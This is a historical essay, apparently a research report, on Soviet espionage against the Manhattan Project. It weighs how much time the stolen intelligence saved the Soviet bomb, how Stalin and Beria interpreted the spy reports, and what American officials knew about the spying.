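The date is too early for a spy at Los Alamos, since the scientists only moved there in the spring of 1943. But much of the rest fits Hall, who was alive in 1992 and whose courier in August 1945 was Lona Cohen. Yatskov knew about Hall at first hand, having received Sax at the consulate. Yatskov may have altered the details to protect Hall, though nobody has shown that he did.

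A real cover name added to the confusion. The cables mention a source called "Fogel" and later "Pers", which is Russian for "Persian", and some writers expanded it to Perseus. In 1999 an article in the British magazine *The Spectator* alleged that Pers was Peierls and that Tina was his wife. Dombey and a colleague replied that Peierls was at Los Alamos while Pers was in New York. The notebooks later showed that Pers was Russell McNutt, an engineer at the New York firm designing the Oak Ridge plant. He supplied drawings of parts of the plant and turned down a job there in 1945. Perseus, the master spy at Los Alamos, is probably a blend of these two men.

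### What Moscow held, and when

Soviet scientists did not always have the information that the KGB held. In the documents that Powers examined, the first clear reference to Los Alamos and Oak Ridge dates from February 1945, but Vassiliev's notes show KGB officers planning to watch both places a year earlier. Either Kurchatov did not get this information promptly or the papers showing that he did remain closed. In the autumn of 1945 the KGB complained that Kurchatov's laboratory had barely used some 3,000 pages it had supplied.

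By the time Bohr wrote to Roosevelt in July 1944, Moscow already knew that the project existed, that Britain and the United States were working together, and where some of the main sites were, so a small disclosure would have told the Soviets little. But the details of implosion reached them only in February 1945, five months after Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal at Hyde Park, so in 1944 the Americans still had important technical secrets to share or keep.

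| By | What Moscow held | Main sources | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1941 | Secret British papers on the feasibility of a uranium bomb and the government's plans for one | Cairncross, with a possible warning from Maclean; Fuchs had just begun | Firm knowledge of an American bomb programme |
| End of 1943 | British research on bomb theory and uranium separation; some American reports, several of them old; word of a new laboratory in Chicago | Fuchs through the GRU, Broda, Hiskey's conversations | Any productive source inside the American laboratories |
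| End of 1944 | Fuchs's papers on gaseous diffusion; drawings of part of the separation plant; an American reactor design and many other reports; Hall's first account of Los Alamos | Fuchs, Broda, McNutt, Hall, the unknown visitor to the consulate | A detailed account of implosion |
| July 1945 | A description of the plutonium bomb; Hall's second report; an account of electromagnetic separation; British papers on metallurgy; the approximate date of the first test | Fuchs, Hall, Norwood, with lesser material from Greenglass, McNutt and May | An agent's report on the test, which the KGB was still requesting from New York on 7 August |

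## How much time did espionage save the Soviet bomb project?

Moscow had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 but did not test one until 29 August 1949. Most estimates of the time espionage saved are one or two years. The stolen design did not save more time because the Soviets also needed several kilograms of plutonium, and to make it they had to find uranium ore, purify graphite, and build reactors and chemical plants.

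### What the stolen papers replaced

Soviet physicists had worked out some of the main ideas themselves. In 1941 Yulii Khariton, who later ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Germany invaded before they could publish. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway argues that these physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though probably more slowly.

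The Soviet government did not yet want a bomb. Soviet experts had assumed that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that secret reports from abroad changed their view. Even so, the first British papers went unused for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume on 28 September 1942. When Kurchatov read the Maud Committee's report that autumn, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

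The stolen papers then helped Kurchatov choose between uranium-235 and plutonium. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory, writes that Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after he learned that Fermi's reactor in Chicago had worked. This was risky, because nobody in the Soviet Union had any plutonium to study. The decision turned out well, because Soviet engineers did not master the production of highly enriched uranium until about 1950.

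Kurchatov also had to choose a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. The British had favoured heavy water, and the physicist Abram Alikhanov argued for it, but the Soviets had hardly any, and Kurchatov insisted on graphite. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) credits Soviet experiments and industrial analysis with showing that graphite reactors could produce plutonium a year sooner. That may be right, but Kurchatov also knew that a graphite reactor had already run in Chicago, which must have made it easier to defend his choice.

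The most valuable warning was that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, releasing neutrons. If a gun fires one piece of plutonium into another, these neutrons start the chain reaction before the pieces have come together, and the bomb blows itself apart after releasing very little energy. Holloway says this was completely new to the Soviets, who had no samples large enough to measure. Their first reactor did not start until December 1946. Without Fuchs, they would probably have discovered the problem about two years later, perhaps after a lot of work on a plutonium gun that could never have worked.

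### Kurchatov's intuition and Khariton's experiments

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. According to Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and other physicists then did the work independently. Some of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov became famous for his scientific intuition, which his biographer Igor Golovin emphasized. After reading some of Kurchatov's reports on the stolen papers, Holloway wrote in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that this intuition rested on detailed knowledge of what the Americans were doing.

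Having scientists rediscover answers they did not know existed was a slow way to use intelligence, but it tested the material. A report might be wrong by accident, or the British or Americans might have planted it. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the information would have been useless without Soviet physicists' own calculations.

By late 1944 Kurchatov had plenty of information about what the Americans were building, but no means of building it himself. Laboratory No. 2, which he founded in Moscow in April 1943, began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles, and it had about 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. On 29 September 1944 he told Beria that he had spent a month on 3,000 pages of new material from abroad, which may be the papers that the KGB later complained he had barely used. He also said that the Soviet effort was still in a completely unsatisfactory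 state. The worst problems were raw materials and uranium separation.

Stalin gave the project absolute priority only after Hiroshima. Kurchatov and Khariton then decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because, Khariton told Holloway, they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Pyotr Kapitsa, by then a member of the committee that supervised the project, disagreed. In a November 1945 letter to Stalin, published in part by The Independent, he objected that they were merely trying everything the Americans had done instead of finding their own way.

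Copying still took a great deal of work. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team "had to check everything for themselves" because they could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. The weapons laboratory, founded in April 1946, had only 36 research staff in 1947. Chernyshev reports that it set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb, in dozens of experiments with a ton each and hundreds of smaller ones. The team needed to know how metals behave under extreme pressure, and how to make many separate detonations merge into one wave moving inwards. The team knew from Fuchs's papers which design would work, so they did not have to compare it with others, but they still had to learn how to make it.

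Beria never fully trusted the scientists or the papers. He had sent a physicist, Mikhail Meshcheryakov, to observe the American bomb tests in the Pacific in 1946. Minutes after the Soviet test in 1949, Beria asked him whether it had looked like the American ones.

### Why uranium set the pace

Espionage could not supply the uranium ore the project needed. Before the war the Soviet Union had little use for uranium, and most of its known deposits were poor and scattered across Central Asia. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, describes a large search in 1943 and 1944 that found nothing new. In 1944 Beria's police took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them, but in the spring of 1945 they could still count only 430 tons of available ore. According to Chernyshev, Soviet mines produced 2 tons of uranium concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. Kurchatov had asked for 100 tons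 of uranium over those two years.

The Americans had tried to make the Soviet uranium shortage permanent. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's purchasing organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments started looking for it, but the shortage hampered the Soviet project when it mattered most.

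In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to defeated Germany to look for uranium and found about 100 tons hidden in a town called Neustadt. The experimental reactor in Moscow, F-1, used just under 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide, so this one find could have filled it. Khariton later reported Kurchatov's estimate of how much time the uranium saved. Holloway gives it as a year on the first reactor, while Chernyshev quotes Kurchatov as saying "several years". Even by the lower estimate, this find saved about as much time as some Russian authors credit to all the spying.

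More uranium came from mines in the Soviet zone of Germany and in Czechoslovakia. Chernyshev writes that by 1949 about 73 per cent of the Soviet Union's accumulated uranium had come from abroad. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe.

Besides uranium, a graphite reactor needs graphite with almost no boron, because boron absorbs neutrons. Soviet industry had to learn to make this graphite by the hundred tons. The first production reactor, in the Urals, held 150 tons of uranium and more than 1,000 tons of graphite. It reached full power in June 1948. The plant that extracted plutonium from the irradiated uranium opened that December, and the metal hemispheres for the bomb were not ready until August 1949, the month of the test. Chernyshev notes that hundreds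 of workers, half of them girls and young women, received high doses of radiation.

Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947 and missed that date by two years even though he had the American design, which is good evidence that the design was not what held him back. The American schedule is further evidence. The Americans took about two years and seven months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, and the Soviets took about two years and eight months. Unlike the Americans, the Soviets had a description of the finished weapon, but they were also rebuilding a country that had lost 27 million people.

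Chernyshev goes further, arguing that even if the Soviet government had made the bomb a priority before August 1945, the test would hardly have come much sooner, because there was no uranium. Gordin also thinks that the uranium shortage, ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviets most, and that the physics was the easier part. He thinks American forecasters who knew about these obstacles went wrong because they did not allow for what Stalin could force a country to do.

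### One year or two?

Kovalchuk and colleagues say that intelligence shortened the work by about a year because it saved effort and resources and sometimes prevented mistakes. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of about two years, "according to some estimates", without saying whose. Neither figure comes from a detailed reconstruction of how the project would have gone without espionage.

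Some of the people making these judgements also have reputations to protect. Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, and Chernyshev at the laboratory that Khariton directed. Former intelligence officers had the opposite interest, and in the early 1990s some of them claimed most of the credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for it. The quarrel was bitter, and Holloway wrote in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that one question behind it was whether Russia was condemned always to catch up by stealing or borrowing from the West.

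Later Soviet bombs offer a rough check on how much time espionage saved. In 1948 Khariton's laboratory began work on four more weapons with different physical designs, and in September 1951 it tested a second bomb, with a yield of 38 kilotons against roughly 20 for the first. The first Soviet bomb to use enriched uranium also dates from 1951. Two other routes therefore led to a bomb about two years after the copy. This can't prove that a project without spies would have finished in 1951, because the scientists had spent years on the copy, which took time from their own designs but also taught them how to build those designs.

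The larger uncertainty is how long Khariton's team would have needed to design a plutonium bomb unaided. They could not have tested one before the plutonium was ready in the summer of 1949. If they could have finished their own design by then, Fuchs's description saved them work but no time. If they would have needed until 1951, it saved them two years. Nobody can settle this, because they never had to design one unaided.

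Even if the uranium supply set the pace, espionage probably saved some time, because the intelligence also helped with production. It led Soviet leaders to set up a laboratory in 1943 and encouraged Kurchatov to bet on plutonium and probably on graphite. A project started from nothing in August 1945 would have had the German uranium but no reactor design to use it in. One or two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate, and the lower end fits the uranium shortage better.

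Moscow also learned some things from the Americans without espionage. A CIA study of why the agency failed to predict the 1949 test mentions espionage alongside published information, the help of German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb could work. The bombing of Hiroshima provided that certainty. Much of the published information was in the Smyth Report, which the Soviets printed in an edition of 30,000 copies.

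### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb design that Soviet spies stole was wrong. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei, and it needs a fission bomb to create the necessary heat. During the war the physicist Edward Teller had worked at Los Alamos on a design known as the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a mass of hydrogen fuel and the burning would spread through it. According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990), Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. He passed an account of the design to the Soviets in 1948.

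Soviet leaders responded by setting up two groups. They gave Fuchs's information to Zeldovich's group and withheld it from the other, led by Igor Tamm, whose students included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov proposed a different design, with alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. The Soviets exploded this "layer cake" in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Zeldovich's group, meanwhile, pursued its version of the Super, which the Soviets called the "tube" and gave up only in early 1954.

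The Americans had failed with the same idea. In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. Fuchs was already in prison by then. The Americans tested the principle in November 1952, and the Soviets tested their own version three years later.

American scientists argued about how much Fuchs's leak had helped the Soviets long before they could see any Soviet evidence. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the early hydrogen bomb programme had been wrong, so the Russians must have failed too if they had relied on Fuchs. Edward Teller replied that the Russians might have modified the early ideas and got ahead. He also feared that Fuchs had told them about compression by radiation, which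 had come up at the 1946 conference.

Bethe and Teller were each partly right. Holloway describes the work of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist with access to the presidential archive. Goncharov found that Fuchs had passed on the idea of compression by radiation, as Teller believed, although Fuchs later told the FBI that he had not. But Bethe was right that Fuchs's information did not give the Soviets a workable design. Soviet scientists did not see how to use the idea, just as Teller and Ulam did not before 1951.

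It is harder to say whether the leak delayed the Soviets. Zeldovich's group spent years on an approach that failed, but the Americans had tried the same approach without being misled by spies. Intelligence on American work also first aroused Soviet interest in hydrogen weapons. But public news got the project moving. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead, and Beria did nothing. After Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the weapon, Beria demanded draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them within the month.

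Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was so useful because the Americans had nearly finished it and soon showed that it worked. Nobody had built the Super, so the Soviets could learn from his account what the Americans believed about it, but they still had to find out whether it was true.

### What secrecy could buy

The history of the Soviet project supports Bohr, Bush and Conant's argument that the American lead would not last. If the Americans had kept every technical secret, the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949. Groves's forecast that the Soviets would need twenty years would still have been badly wrong.

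A delay of a year or two could still have mattered to American military planners. By Chernyshev's figures, the United States had 110 bombs in 1948 and 235 in 1949, so its advantage was growing quickly. Anyone who thought the monopoly was restraining Stalin had a reason to want it to last longer, even though a delay could not make the secret permanent.

The possible harm from sharing technical information was also limited. By the summer of 1945, the Soviets already had most of what the Americans could have told them about the design of the plutonium bomb. The Americans could have helped more with the engineering of reactors and separation plants, where the Soviets had long delays, and this might have brought the test forward. But the Soviets would still have had to mine the uranium and make the plutonium.

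The content of an American offer would therefore have mattered as much as the decision to make one. An offer on Bush and Conant's terms, which left out manufacturing details, would have given Stalin mostly what his physicists already knew or could work out, and very little help with the factories that were delaying them.

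## How did Stalin interpret what his spies told him?

Almost four years passed between the first detailed reports on the British bomb project and Stalin's order for an all-out Soviet effort. The war against Germany accounts for much of the delay. But few people in the Soviet government had access to the reports, and Lavrenty Beria, who controlled most of the reports, did not trust them. Stalin himself does not seem to have expected the bomb to change his dealings with the Americans until one destroyed Hiroshima. If so, telling him about the bomb in 1944 would have been less pointless than it seems, even though his spies had already reported on it.

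### How the reports reached Stalin

From the autumn of 1940, Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for foreign work on nuclear weapons. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, used the Russian atomic ministry's published documents to trace what became of their findings. By early October 1941 both the KGB and the GRU had reported that Britain was working on a uranium bomb. The KGB had estimates of the bomb's power and the uranium it would need, and had learned of a decision to begin work on a British uranium plant at once. V. A. Kravchenko summarised this for Beria and asked him to have the material checked and to propose a commission of leading physicists, but Beria let the matter drop.

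Historians explain this in two ways. The better-known one is that Beria suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a letter in which one KGB officer told another that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on work with no future. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the papers from the Cambridge spies looked too good to Beria, who for a while doubted the spies themselves. The suspicion was reasonable enough, since a false story about uranium would have been a cheap way to make a rival waste money. Zhang argues instead that Beria feared an inquiry might cause a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally.

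Both may be true. The evidence for what Beria did is better than the evidence for his reasons, because the officer was recalling events afterward and intelligence veterans had an interest in showing that their superiors had ignored good work.

Beria seems to have changed his mind after Fuchs warned at the end of 1941 that the Americans had started a project and the Germans might have one too. In March 1942 he prepared a report for Stalin that proposed a scientific advisory body. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a journal review of Holloway's book, says Beria was the first to alert Stalin to the British and American plans, early in 1942. But Zhang found that the written report did not go to Stalin until 6 October, too late to prompt his order to resume uranium research, which he had given eight days earlier. Beria may have told him in person before then, and a conversation might have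 left no record.

Stalin also heard from the physicist Georgii Flerov, who wrote to him in April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. Flerov had noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. That spring Sergei Kaftanov, the science official of Stalin's war cabinet, obtained a captured German general's notebook from the GRU. It contained calculations for an atomic bomb, and Kaftanov told Stalin about it. The German threat may therefore have mattered as much to Stalin as the British papers in 1942.

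Soviet scientists were little help at this stage, because the secret services kept almost all the reports to themselves. From May 1942 the GRU asked the Academy of Sciences whether foreign work on atomic energy could have a military use, but did not share its best evidence. The academy replied that it had no information about foreign research and thought a weapon unlikely during the war.

Molotov, Stalin's deputy and foreign minister, seems to have been better informed. A KGB officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, later recalled that Molotov had met two senior physicists that autumn and shown them a draft report, presumably stolen, that was meant for the British government. This is also a recollection, but Zhang finds it plausible that the KGB had been supplying Molotov with intelligence.

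After the September order, Stalin and Molotov approved Beria's proposal to share the material outside the secret services. On 27 November 1942 Molotov had Kurchatov read it. Kurchatov wrote his first assessment the same day and concluded that the Soviet Union had fallen behind Britain and America in every part of uranium research.

### A small programme

Kurchatov was allowed to read the reports but received little money or staff. Molotov supervised the project until late 1944, and it had to compete with everything else the army needed. On 16 May 1944, Bohr, who was worried about Soviet competition, met Churchill without success. Three days later, Kurchatov stated formally that the method of making atomic bombs was now clear. He still thought it necessary to add that the stolen material, together with Soviet calculations and experiments, had disproved the common Soviet opinion that the uranium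 problem had no technical solution.

In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria, the second most powerful man in the country, and contrasted the poor state of Soviet work with a foreign effort larger than any in the history of science (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). The letter shows that he knew roughly how big the Manhattan Project was. Beria took over the Soviet project at the end of 1944, and the work sped up.

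The increase was still modest. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, at the start of that year. The request is only indirect evidence of what Stalin thought, since Beria may have asked for what he expected to get. But neither man seems to have thought the end of the war in Europe called for a crash programme.

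### The comparison with June 1941

Stalin had misjudged his spies before, when he refused to act on warnings that Germany was about to invade. Holloway's 2014 chapter *Stalin and Intelligence* compares that case with his handling of atomic intelligence. Holloway notes that the warnings before June 1941 were not all consistent, so Stalin had some choice about what to believe. In Holloway's view, Stalin deliberately kept his distance from the intelligence services' findings both times and relied on his own judgment. In 1941 this nearly led to disaster, but according to the chapter's summary, he was "undoubtedly correct" about the bomb.

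That verdict is fair for the early years. A bomb that might be ready in three years could not stop the German army, and the Soviet Union could not have built one in time to use against Germany. The verdict is harder to defend for the summer of 1945, when the war in Europe was over and the KGB was describing a finished weapon.

The comparison also has a weak point, because before June 1941 Stalin was rejecting warnings that had reached him, whereas much of the early atomic intelligence never did. Zhang blames the secret services, arguing that they slowed the decision by keeping the reports to themselves. This seems to explain the delay in 1941 and 1942 better than Stalin's temperament does. By 1945 Stalin was signing papers that expanded the project, so ignorance of its existence cannot explain why he moved so slowly.

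The last report before the American test illustrates the difficulty. Merkulov, the head of state security, addressed it to Beria on 10 July 1945, and the National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) reproduces it in translation. The report gave the test date as 10 July, six days too early. It described a bomb weighing about three tons, with a five-kilogram plutonium sphere inside and an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT.

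Stalin left for the Potsdam conference on 16 July. The Russian editors think it "quite possible" that Beria gave him the information before then. The original is missing from Beria's papers, which they treat as indirect evidence that he handed it to Stalin, but they had not looked for it in Stalin's papers.

Even if Stalin read the letter, it would not have prepared him well for Hiroshima. The tested bomb was three or four times as powerful as estimated. The letter also does not mention Japan, although the KGB's file contains Fuchs's warning about the Pacific war. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Stalin knew about the plan.

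Holloway also infers from Stalin's actions that the bombing of Hiroshima surprised him. The Soviet Union had promised to enter the war against Japan in return for territory and for rights in Manchuria, and it was moving half a million troops east. If Japan surrendered first, Stalin might lose both. Yet he kept to the planned date of 10 August even after Truman's remark to him at Potsdam, and he brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an army that size is hard to hurry, and two days may have been all that Stalin's generals could gain.

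According to Soviet memoirs of Potsdam, Stalin talked at once about speeding up the atomic project. The formal decree came only on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, although the KGB had supplied the bomb's design two months before the decree. It set up a special committee to run the project and a new directorate to build the plants. The following January, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

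### What Moscow made of being kept out

Soviet leaders had a particular reason to notice that their allies were hiding the bomb. In September 1942, the month of Stalin's uranium order, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to share, on request, information about weapons that either was using or might use against the common enemy. A government that refused had to give a reason. Churchill had offered Stalin the arrangement in Moscow that August, when he told him there would be no early second front in Europe, and Molotov signed it.

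Turchetti shows that the Anglo-Soviet agreement became awkward for the British after the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. If the Soviets asked about atomic energy, the British would have to reveal their agreement with the Americans to explain why they could not answer. Oliver Lyttelton, the minister responsible, tried to replace the arrangement with a three-way treaty, but the Americans declined and he let the Anglo-Soviet agreement fall into disuse. Moscow therefore had a written claim to atomic information, and it knew from its spies that the British had that information. Asking for it would have been awkward for Moscow too, since a precise question could have shown how much it already knew.

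It is much less clear whether Soviet leaders took this as a sign of hostility. They also kept many secrets from their allies, and British officials complained that they refused to share even details of air turbines designed by Kapitsa. Because they treated secrecy as normal, an ally's secret weapon may not have surprised them. But the Americans had released technical details of 246 items to the Soviets by the end of 1944, which would have made American silence about the bomb easier to notice.

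Moscow may not have seen the text of the Quebec Agreement. Russian accounts credit Ruth Werner, the agent who met Fuchs in England under the code name "Sonia", with reporting its terms. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, a detailed study of the claim, finds the published accounts too contradictory to rely on. If Werner did report the terms, Moscow would have known that its allies had bound each other to secrecy.

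The KGB heard that the secrecy was aimed at the Soviet Union, because Ruth Greenglass had passed on her husband's remark about it, but this does not show what Stalin concluded. There is almost no record of what he thought, before Hiroshima, about being kept out. Foreigners could not find out by asking. Smith (1946) reported in an April telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, that Soviet officials and citizens rarely dared to mention atomic energy to them.

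The record is better after the bombing, because Stalin's papers contain summaries of foreign news from the Soviet agency TASS. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *TASS Digest, 'Reactions to Truman's Message to Congress about the Atomic Bomb'* (1945), dated 9 October, includes the comment that Truman's plan to talk first with Britain and Canada would keep atomic energy secret from the Soviet Union, at least for a time. *TASS Digest, 'The Mexican Press about Byrnes' Statement; etc.'* (1945), dated three days later, reported that the United States refused to share technical information about the bomb. Stalin's staff were therefore sending him reports in the autumn of 1945 that the Soviet Union was being excluded, but the digests do not record his reaction.

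In American Experience's interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and his colleagues thought the bombing was directed against them. They believed Japan was about to lose anyway, so they saw no military need for it and concluded that the Americans wanted to deprive them of their gains in the Far East and frighten them into concessions in Europe. A British journalist in Moscow, quoted by PBS, wrote that the news had "an acutely depressing effect on everybody". Years of concealment would have made Stalin's interpretation easier to believe, but this is an inference, and he could have drawn the same conclusion from the explosion alone.

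One remark suggests that Stalin readily believed intelligence about Western scheming, though it cannot establish a pattern. *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (Gomulka, 1945) records his claim in November 1945 to have "absolutely sure information" that the British ambassador in Warsaw was arranging everything he did with Stanisław Mikołajczyk, the leader of the Polish Peasants' Party. Stalin did not name his source, and he showed none of Beria's old caution about such information.

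### Why Stalin feared diplomacy more than war

Holloway's main finding about the years after Hiroshima is that Stalin expected the Americans to use their atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, a practice historians call atomic diplomacy. He did not expect them to attack him soon.

Holloway infers that Stalin expected the next great war in perhaps twenty or thirty years and thought it would start among the capitalist powers. Some of the evidence is that he began to demobilise the army and return factories to civilian work in May and June 1945 and continued through 1946 and 1947. In July 1945 he told the Chinese statesman T. V. Soong that Germany and Japan would rise again, as Germany had within twenty years of its defeat in 1918. In a February 1946 speech he said the country needed at least three five-year plans to prepare for "all contingencies". The remark to Soong came before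 Hiroshima, so it cannot show what effect the bomb had, but the speech and the continued demobilisation fit the same view.

The evidence that Stalin feared political pressure depends more on memory. Holloway cites an explanation that Stalin gave to the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who recalled it long afterwards. But a message from the time also supports this. Stalin accused Molotov of being too soft on the British and Americans and argued that if they thought they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep doing it.

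Spying may have helped to keep Stalin calm about war. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Moscow knew through Fuchs that the Americans had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to defeat the Soviet Union. Without that information, Stalin would have had more reason to fear a sudden attack. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He had reasons to say this in public whether or not he believed it, but the small American stockpile made it easier for him to believe.

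Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko describe a more frightened Stalin. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, he was sure that the Americans meant to deploy the bomb against Russia and defeat socialism. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Stalin could have believed that the Americans would attack one day without expecting it soon. The demobilisation is hard to explain if he thought an attack was close. On either view he would have wanted his own bomb, and Holloway writes that the danger for him was "the American monopoly of the bomb" rather than the weapon itself.

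Stalin expected pressure and thought any concession would look like proof that the bomb worked as a threat, so Soviet diplomats became less willing to agree to Western terms, including in the later talks on international control. Holloway thinks this resistance broke up the wartime alliance faster than Stalin intended.

### What a formal offer could have added

The spies told Moscow a great deal about the bomb but much less about how Roosevelt thought it would change the postwar world, and there is no sign that Stalin had worked this out himself. He could have learned it from a private approach by the president, since Roosevelt would hardly have raised an ordinary weapon as something for the two governments to settle. Beria might have suspected a bluff, but he could not have kept the approach in a file for months, as he did with his own report in 1942.

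The same conversation might also have started the crash programme a year early. Kurchatov was pleading for support in September 1944, and a word from Roosevelt could have won him the backing he got after Hiroshima. He would have gained staff and money sooner, but not much uranium, because most of what he eventually used lay in territory that Germany still held. Disclosure in 1944 might therefore have shortened the American lead by some months, a real loss but a much smaller one than officials who believed in a twenty-year monopoly would have expected.

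## What did Washington know about the spying, and how did it affect American policy?

From 1943 American leaders knew that Soviet agents were trying to steal the secrets of the bomb. They believed that their security officers had stopped most of the theft, and they learned only in 1949, from the decrypted cables, that a scientist at Los Alamos had been working for Moscow. What they knew did little to change their policy. Roosevelt and then Truman kept hiding the project from an ally they knew was spying on it. The spying became a serious political problem only after newspapers began covering it in the winter of 1945 to 1946. It is hard to say how much it hurt the chances of an agreement, because most Americans opposed sharing the bomb before they had heard of any atomic spies.

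### The spies they caught

In February 1943 American security officers learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, which was working on uranium separation. According to OSTI's historians, the officers put the physicists under surveillance and, where they could, had them drafted into the army, which could post them away from sensitive work. Early in 1944 the FBI came to suspect several employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and the Manhattan Project dismissed them at once.

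Clarence Hiskey, the chemist whose loose talk had reached the KGB in 1942, also worked at the Chicago laboratory. Klehr and Haynes report in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that the FBI and Army intelligence identified him as a Soviet spy years before the public heard of Fuchs or Hall. The agencies also watched his controller, Arthur Adams, a Soviet officer living illegally in the United States. Adams belonged to the GRU, which may be why the KGB failed to recruit Hiskey. According to CrimeReads, agents tapped Adams's telephone, bugged his New York hotel room and sat behind him in cinemas. But nobody arrested him, and he disappeared one afternoon in January 1946 after going back to his office.

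At least one of the cases may not have been espionage. In the summer of 1944 agents followed Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, to a meeting with two Soviet officials, where naval investigators were already waiting. Groves later told senior officials in Washington that Kamen had given away secrets of uranium separation. Kamen said they had discussed only medical uses of radioactive isotopes, and Gregg Herken observes in the *Notes for Chapter Seven* of Brotherhood of the Bomb that the FBI's report does not contradict Kamen.

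The project's security officers thought they were stopping the spying. According to a page on espionage in the project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action in each case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The government released that page only decades later. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reprints the passage, along with proud descriptions of undercover work. One agent spent over two years as a hotel clerk, and another started as a bellhop and became bell captain within months.

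By the end of that year Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos, and Soviet intelligence had reached all three. The physicist Luis Alvarez worked beside Hall on an implosion experiment and never suspected him. Kimball (2007) writes in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet espionage had penetrated the Manhattan Project. That is a fair description of Berkeley, but Washington did not know that Los Alamos was leaking too.

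### Roosevelt's silence

Roosevelt worried about leaks to Moscow before anyone had shown him evidence of one. In December 1942 he cut back the exchange of atomic research with Britain. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, says he did so partly because he thought the Anglo-Soviet agreement on weapons obliged London to pass on American secrets. The agreement actually allowed either government to refuse. His scientific advisers had a better argument for caution. Bischof (2010), in *The Nuclear Age*, a review of Craig and Radchenko's book on the bomb and the Cold War, recounts that they feared full collaboration with the British would increase the risk of espionage. Their fear was justified, though they did not yet know about Broda or Fuchs.

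In the summer of 1943, Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to resume the exchange after assuring him that Britain would not even tell the Soviets that the research existed. The two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August. On 9 September, Stimson told the president that spies "are already getting information about vital secrets and sending them to Russia".

Roosevelt had known about the spying for almost a year when Bohr came to see him in August 1944, so Bohr's warning that some information might have leaked was not news to him. Bernstein thinks Roosevelt's friendliness to Bohr was a "genial deception" of the kind he often practised on visitors. Bernstein notes that Roosevelt told Felix Frankfurter the bomb "worried him to death", then called for an investigation into how Frankfurter had heard of it.

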